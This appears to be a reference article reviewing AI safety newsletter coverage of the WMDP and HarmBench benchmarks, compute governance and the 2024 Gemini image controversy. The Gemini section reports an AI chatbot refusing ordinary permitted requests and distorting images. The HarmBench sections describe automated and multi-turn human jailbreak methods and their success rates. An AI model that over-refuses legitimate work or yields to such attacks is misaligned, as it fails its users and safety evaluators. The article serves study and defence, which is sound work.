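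CAIS concluded that current chatbots were "not clearly a biosecurity threat" but warned that later ones might be. It noted that some of the models in the trials had refused to answer, and that critics thought OpenAI had set too high a bar for statistical significance. RAND and OpenAI had published these first experiments in January, and both had found that the models' dangerous knowledge had little effect. The WMDP paper cites both results, but the article in issue 32 reports that models have dangerous knowledge without mentioning them.

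The trials do not make WMDP pointless. Li and colleagues addressed the common objection that attackers are held back by a lack of materials and laboratory equipment rather than knowledge. They replied that automation and outsourced laboratory work may make equipment easier to get, and that some knowledge helps people get around the other obstacles. Their argument is about future conditions, so an experiment with 2023 models could not settle it.

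Models have since improved a great deal, and the results now depend on what researchers measure. In April 2025, SecureBio, CAIS and others published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The following month, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people using only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk.

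Laboratory work has shown a smaller effect. In a trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. On this evidence, models from 2025 gave novices substantial help with planning and, at most, modest help with laboratory work.

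WMDP is no longer much use for judging which leading model is more dangerous. GPT-4 already answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, and xAI reported about 87% for Grok 4 in August 2025. The small difference between those scores is little evidence of whether either model could guide a novice through an experiment. Researchers still regularly use the benchmark to test unlearning, which they measure by how far a model's score falls. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, where researchers can download the questions, showed about 25,700 downloads in June 2026.

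The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* opens with President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The November 2026 revision cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead.

### HarmBench

WMDP measures what a model knows, whereas HarmBench measures how it behaves when attacked. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to fix a problem in research on automated red teaming, in which one program searches for prompts that make another misbehave. They counted at least nine ways of scoring such attacks in earlier work, so nobody could tell which attacks or defences were best.

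HarmBench consists of 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed procedure for testing them. Of these behaviours, 400 involve only text and 110 also include an image. They include cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright infringement. HarmBench draws on the usage policies of four AI companies and leaves out requests that most people would make for innocent reasons.

HarmBench also includes tasks that were meant to be impossible with a search engine, such as requests that refer to a particular document. To check this, one of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 such tasks with Google and could complete none of them, compared with about half of the tasks from two older benchmarks. The check was small, but it bears on RAND and OpenAI's question of whether a model adds anything to what people can already find.

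The main measure is the attack success rate. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*, it is:

$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

The attack method produces a set of prompts, and the model replies to each within a token limit. A classifier, usually itself a language model, judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. If 30 of 100 prompts succeed, the attack's success rate is 30%. A clear attempt counts as a success even when the result is faulty, such as malicious code that does not run, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent.

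Earlier studies used different values of *T*, the length of the model's reply, and Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. Many published comparisons were therefore close to meaningless. HarmBench fixes *T* at 512 tokens.

The researchers then ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every attack failed against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. In six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family, although earlier work had suggested they would be. Robustness varied widely between families, which suggests that it depends more on developers' training methods and data than on model size.

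### Training against attacks

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to develop a defence, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). It trains a model to refuse a pool of attack prompts while an automated attacker keeps improving them, so the model cannot just memorise a fixed list. Ordinary conversations in the training data help preserve the model's general usefulness.

The attack used in training succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Across a wider set of attacks, however, both Llama 2 models were more resistant. R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike the one used in training. The model also did slightly worse on a test of conversation, scoring 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable model without the training.

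The August 2024 study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues revealed a more serious limitation. They had people try to break defended models over several turns of conversation, using HarmBench's behaviours. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated attacks below 10%. So a model with a low attack success rate in HarmBench's original tests resisted those 18 methods, but a determined person may still get through.

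The American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench in their 2024 tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes it as one of the few benchmarks that recur in research on automated red teaming. The review also criticises the attack success rate, because it can change from one session to the next and can mislead when people compare products built for different purposes. HarmBench largely avoids the first problem by having models always choose the most probable next token, but it cannot avoid the second, since a bank's chatbot and a general assistant face different risks.

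In July 2024, CAIS researchers examined safety benchmarks more generally in a study called *Safetywashing*. Across dozens of models, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* argued that a safety benchmark should measure something that does not improve automatically as models become more capable.

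HarmBench does fairly well by this standard, because larger models in a family were no more robust. WMDP does worse, because more capable models tend to know more about everything, including weapons. Zephyr, Mixtral, Yi and GPT-4 rank in the same order on WMDP's biology questions as on MMLU. A high WMDP score on its own therefore mostly indicates a capable model. The benchmark is a better measure of safety when developers compare the same model before and after trying to remove the knowledge.

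## How did it cover computing power and the Gemini image controversy?

In early 2024, AI companies could not buy enough chips to train and run their models. CAIS led issue 30 with the race to get more, but covered how governments might regulate chips only in the Links sections. Google's Gemini chatbot caused a bigger public controversy that February with its pictures of historical people. CAIS covered the controversy in two sentences in issue 32.

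### The race for chips

Issue 30, *Investments in Compute and Military AI*, began with proposals to pause AI development. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety observed that development already has "natural pauses" of months or years, because after releasing a leading model, a developer needs a larger cluster of newer chips to train the next one. Chip shortages lengthen these pauses, and the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had said in September that it could meet only about 80% of its customers' needs.

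A chip shortage is a poor substitute for the pause proposed in the letter, in which developers would stop together and spend the time on safety. During a shortage, researchers keep improving algorithms and smaller models while they wait for chips, and a company that already has its chips can catch up while a rival waits.

Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, more than ten times the number in a cluster that the start-up Inflection AI had announced the previous summer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly raising billions of dollars for a network of chip factories. Elon Musk had repeated a rumour of a cluster of 700,000 next-generation chips "in Kuwait (or something)". CAIS called this twice what Meta and Microsoft would buy that year, but Meta's 350,000 was the total it planned to own, not its purchases for the year.

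CAIS worried that Western governments might struggle to enforce their rules on AI systems trained abroad. It did not mention that the United States had required a licence to export such chips to Kuwait since late 2023. The US government could therefore block the use of American chips in a cluster like the rumoured one, even if it could not regulate how the cluster was used once built.

### Altman's $7 trillion and the compute overhang

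By February, the reported sum for Altman's factories had risen to as much as $7 trillion. In the links of issue 31, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the plan "undermines OpenAI's previously stated safety strategy" of using a lot of compute early to avoid a "compute overhang", a large supply of computing power that AI developers could use but haven't yet.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be safer than a sudden one. If the first such system needed nearly all the chips its developer could get, making it much more powerful would require new factories and data centres, which take years to build and would give people time to adapt. If the same system arrived a decade later, when chips were cheap and plentiful, its developer could expand it almost immediately. Altman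 concluded that AGI should come soon but then develop slowly, a process AI researchers call a slow takeoff.

Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, made the same criticism as CAIS at greater length: if scarce chips would keep the takeoff slow, making them plentiful would speed it up. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise $7 trillion, but calculated that 1% of that sum would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment. He also described the United Arab Emirates as a possible investor, whereas CAIS had said the factories would be built there.

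Readers debated the criticism on the forum LessWrong, in comments on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. One, who worked on AI chips, replied that an overhang requires idle hardware. This reader argued that if every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers can see what each increase in scale does and fix problems before the next. Another answered that anyone worried about too many chips lying around should not want to make more.

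Which of them is right depends largely on timing. If AGI arrived just before Altman's factories opened, the factories would supply its expansion and make the takeoff faster. If it arrived long afterwards, developers would already be using the chips, and the takeoff might still be slow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. More chips would help developers close that gap sooner.

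CAIS did not mention a weakness in the case for starting early. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's post, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader pointed out that AI companies could still greatly increase their spending on compute. If AGI had arrived in 2023, its developer could have bought far more chips than it was using, so the overhang would have been large.

Electricity may also be a tighter constraint than chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion* estimated that a future GPT-7 would need as much power as fifteen Three Gorges Dams produce, supplied close to its data centre. Without that power, extra chips would do little to speed up a takeoff.

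Altman was dismissive at first. Daniel (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that he replied that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters predicting failure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he denied ever saying he was raising $7 trillion. But he wanted heavy investment in compute, and he still called an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest outcome. He did not explain how these positions were compatible, so CAIS's criticism was fair whatever the true sum. After OpenAI signed compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025, Lovely returned to the LessWrong discussion and wrote that his article had "aged quite well".

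### Why regulate chips?

Compute governance got three links in these issues. One was to a paper by researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, started from the observation that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. They identified four properties that make compute easier to govern:

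- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts. The researchers cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, probably above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. By contrast, the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and look up their speed. They have no comparable way to measure the talent of a company's researchers.
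- **Made by few firms.** TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs over 90% of the processors for AI data centres.

Sastry and colleagues also explained why regulating harmful uses would not be enough. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so once someone steals or publishes the weights, regulators may never find all the copies. Training is easier to detect, but a satellite image of a data centre cannot show what its chips are doing, so the operator would have to report that.

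The paper's possible measures ranged from an international register of chips to a system requiring several parties to approve a large training run, like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open. It called the second idea speculative and warned that such a system would give every party a veto over technical progress.

The newsletter also linked to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper proposed putting a security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would let owners prove facts about their work, such as how much computation a training run used, without revealing the data. It could also require a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and disable the chip if the key expired.

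Many chips already have similar features. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers did not design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough, and that some chips would still need physical inspections.

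Research on the idea continued. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, considered how such chips could help countries verify international agreements on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discussed limits on how many chips an owner can link together, and chips that report their location, which would help catch smugglers. *Trusted Chips*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, objected that "trusted" chips still had no clear definition and that discussing them could distract from policy problems.

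### Objections, and thresholds that go stale

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that hackers or an authoritarian government could abuse the power to switch off chips remotely, and warned that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets. They recommended leaving consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, and using the strictest controls only against severe risks.

Even a well-run system could miss the small, specialised models that worried Newsom. AlphaFold 2, for example, needed relatively little compute to become very good at predicting protein shapes. Training will also become harder to detect if developers learn to train large models across many small data centres.

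Progress also makes any fixed threshold outdated. Issue 34, *New Military AI Systems*, linked to a CNAS report which found that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Better algorithms lower the cost by letting a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips also lower the cost, which lets more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are far behind the best.

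A calculation of this reference's own shows how quickly Meta's planned chips could have passed the thresholds that lawmakers were discussing. It assumes that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed:

$$350{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14} = 1.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

At that rate, the chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 hours and California's proposed threshold of 10²⁶ in about eight days. No company would have used all its chips for one training run. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model that year, but even that many would pass the EU's threshold in about 18 days.

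Sastry and colleagues replied that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. Regulators could therefore raise their thresholds over time and keep monitoring the leading developers. This works if the newest models are the main danger, but less well for a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, that remains dangerous after many companies can afford to train models that have it.

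### What happened to the American rules

The third link was to a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Export controls can keep chips out of a country, but customers there can still rent them in American data centres. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalising the rule.

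In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped them that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department agreed in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, who had both worked on the compute governance paper, argued in an article for CNAS that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them. Renting would keep the chips excludable, because the owner could cut a customer off.

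CAIS took a clearer position after these issues. In issue 34 it praised a plan by four senators to require licences for training the largest models and for owning large stocks of advanced chips. In August 2024 it held a workshop on compute governance for 20 people, including 14 professors who specialise in hardware security (Center for AI Safety, 2024). In March 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which urged governments to track advanced AI chips as closely as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. The United States has since loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

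### Gemini's images

At the start of February 2024, Google began letting Gemini create pictures of people. About three weeks later, users began sharing results that were plainly wrong, including black Vikings, a female pope, and black and Asian German soldiers from 1943. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups. Google first conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark", as 9to5Google's *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation* reported. On 22 February it stopped Gemini from creating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

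The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of a football player may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

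The problem probably came from Gemini rather than from Imagen 2, the image model it used. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* described a test of another Google tool that used Imagen 2 without Gemini and produced historically accurate pictures. Chatbots often rewrite a user's request before passing it to an image model, partly because image models tend to produce the most common version of whatever they are asked for. Gemini seems to have added diversity even when the request ruled it out.

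Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, then wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, asking whether the White House had influenced Gemini. In issue 32, the Center for AI Safety reported on the images of Vikings and the pope and on the Republicans' concerns, but not on Google's explanation or the suspension.

### Was it a safety problem?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and is concerned about AI's catastrophic risks, thought the episode deserved far more attention. *The Gemini Incident Continues* (Mowshowitz, 2024) was the second of his two long posts about it within a week. He found Google's explanation inadequate because it left out how the company had missed such an obvious fault before release. He also collected examples of Gemini's text model arguing for one side of a question but refusing to argue for the other. He acknowledged that some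 may have been flukes, and Google had already fixed others.

He treated this as a safety matter mainly because Google had released a leading model that failed on simple, ordinary requests, without anyone jailbreaking it. A company that misses a fault this visible might also miss one that is harder to see and more dangerous.

On the other hand, the harm was slight and Google stopped it within days. Mowshowitz himself noted that Google's shares had fallen only about 1.5% over five days. He also feared that people would associate all AI safety rules with political bias and therefore oppose them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said he had given up on the term "AI safety" and complained that people now used "alignment" for systems that scold their users.

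The Gemini image incident was a minor safety failure, and its main lesson was about testing. Altman drew another lesson on the Lex Fridman Podcast, suggesting that companies publish how their models should behave so that the public can tell a bug from a policy it disagrees with. OpenAI published such a document two months later.

### From Vikings to a White House order

Google began letting Gemini generate pictures of people again in August 2024, using a newer image model and starting with paying users. The political argument continued in March 2025, when Jordan's committee subpoenaed Alphabet for its communications with the executive branch (Goba, 2025, *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*). Jordan also wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, seeking evidence that the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI (Benton Institute,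 *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*).

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example was an unnamed AI model that had changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers. But neutrality is hard to define, and a company that wants government contracts has a reason to adopt the government's view of it. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.
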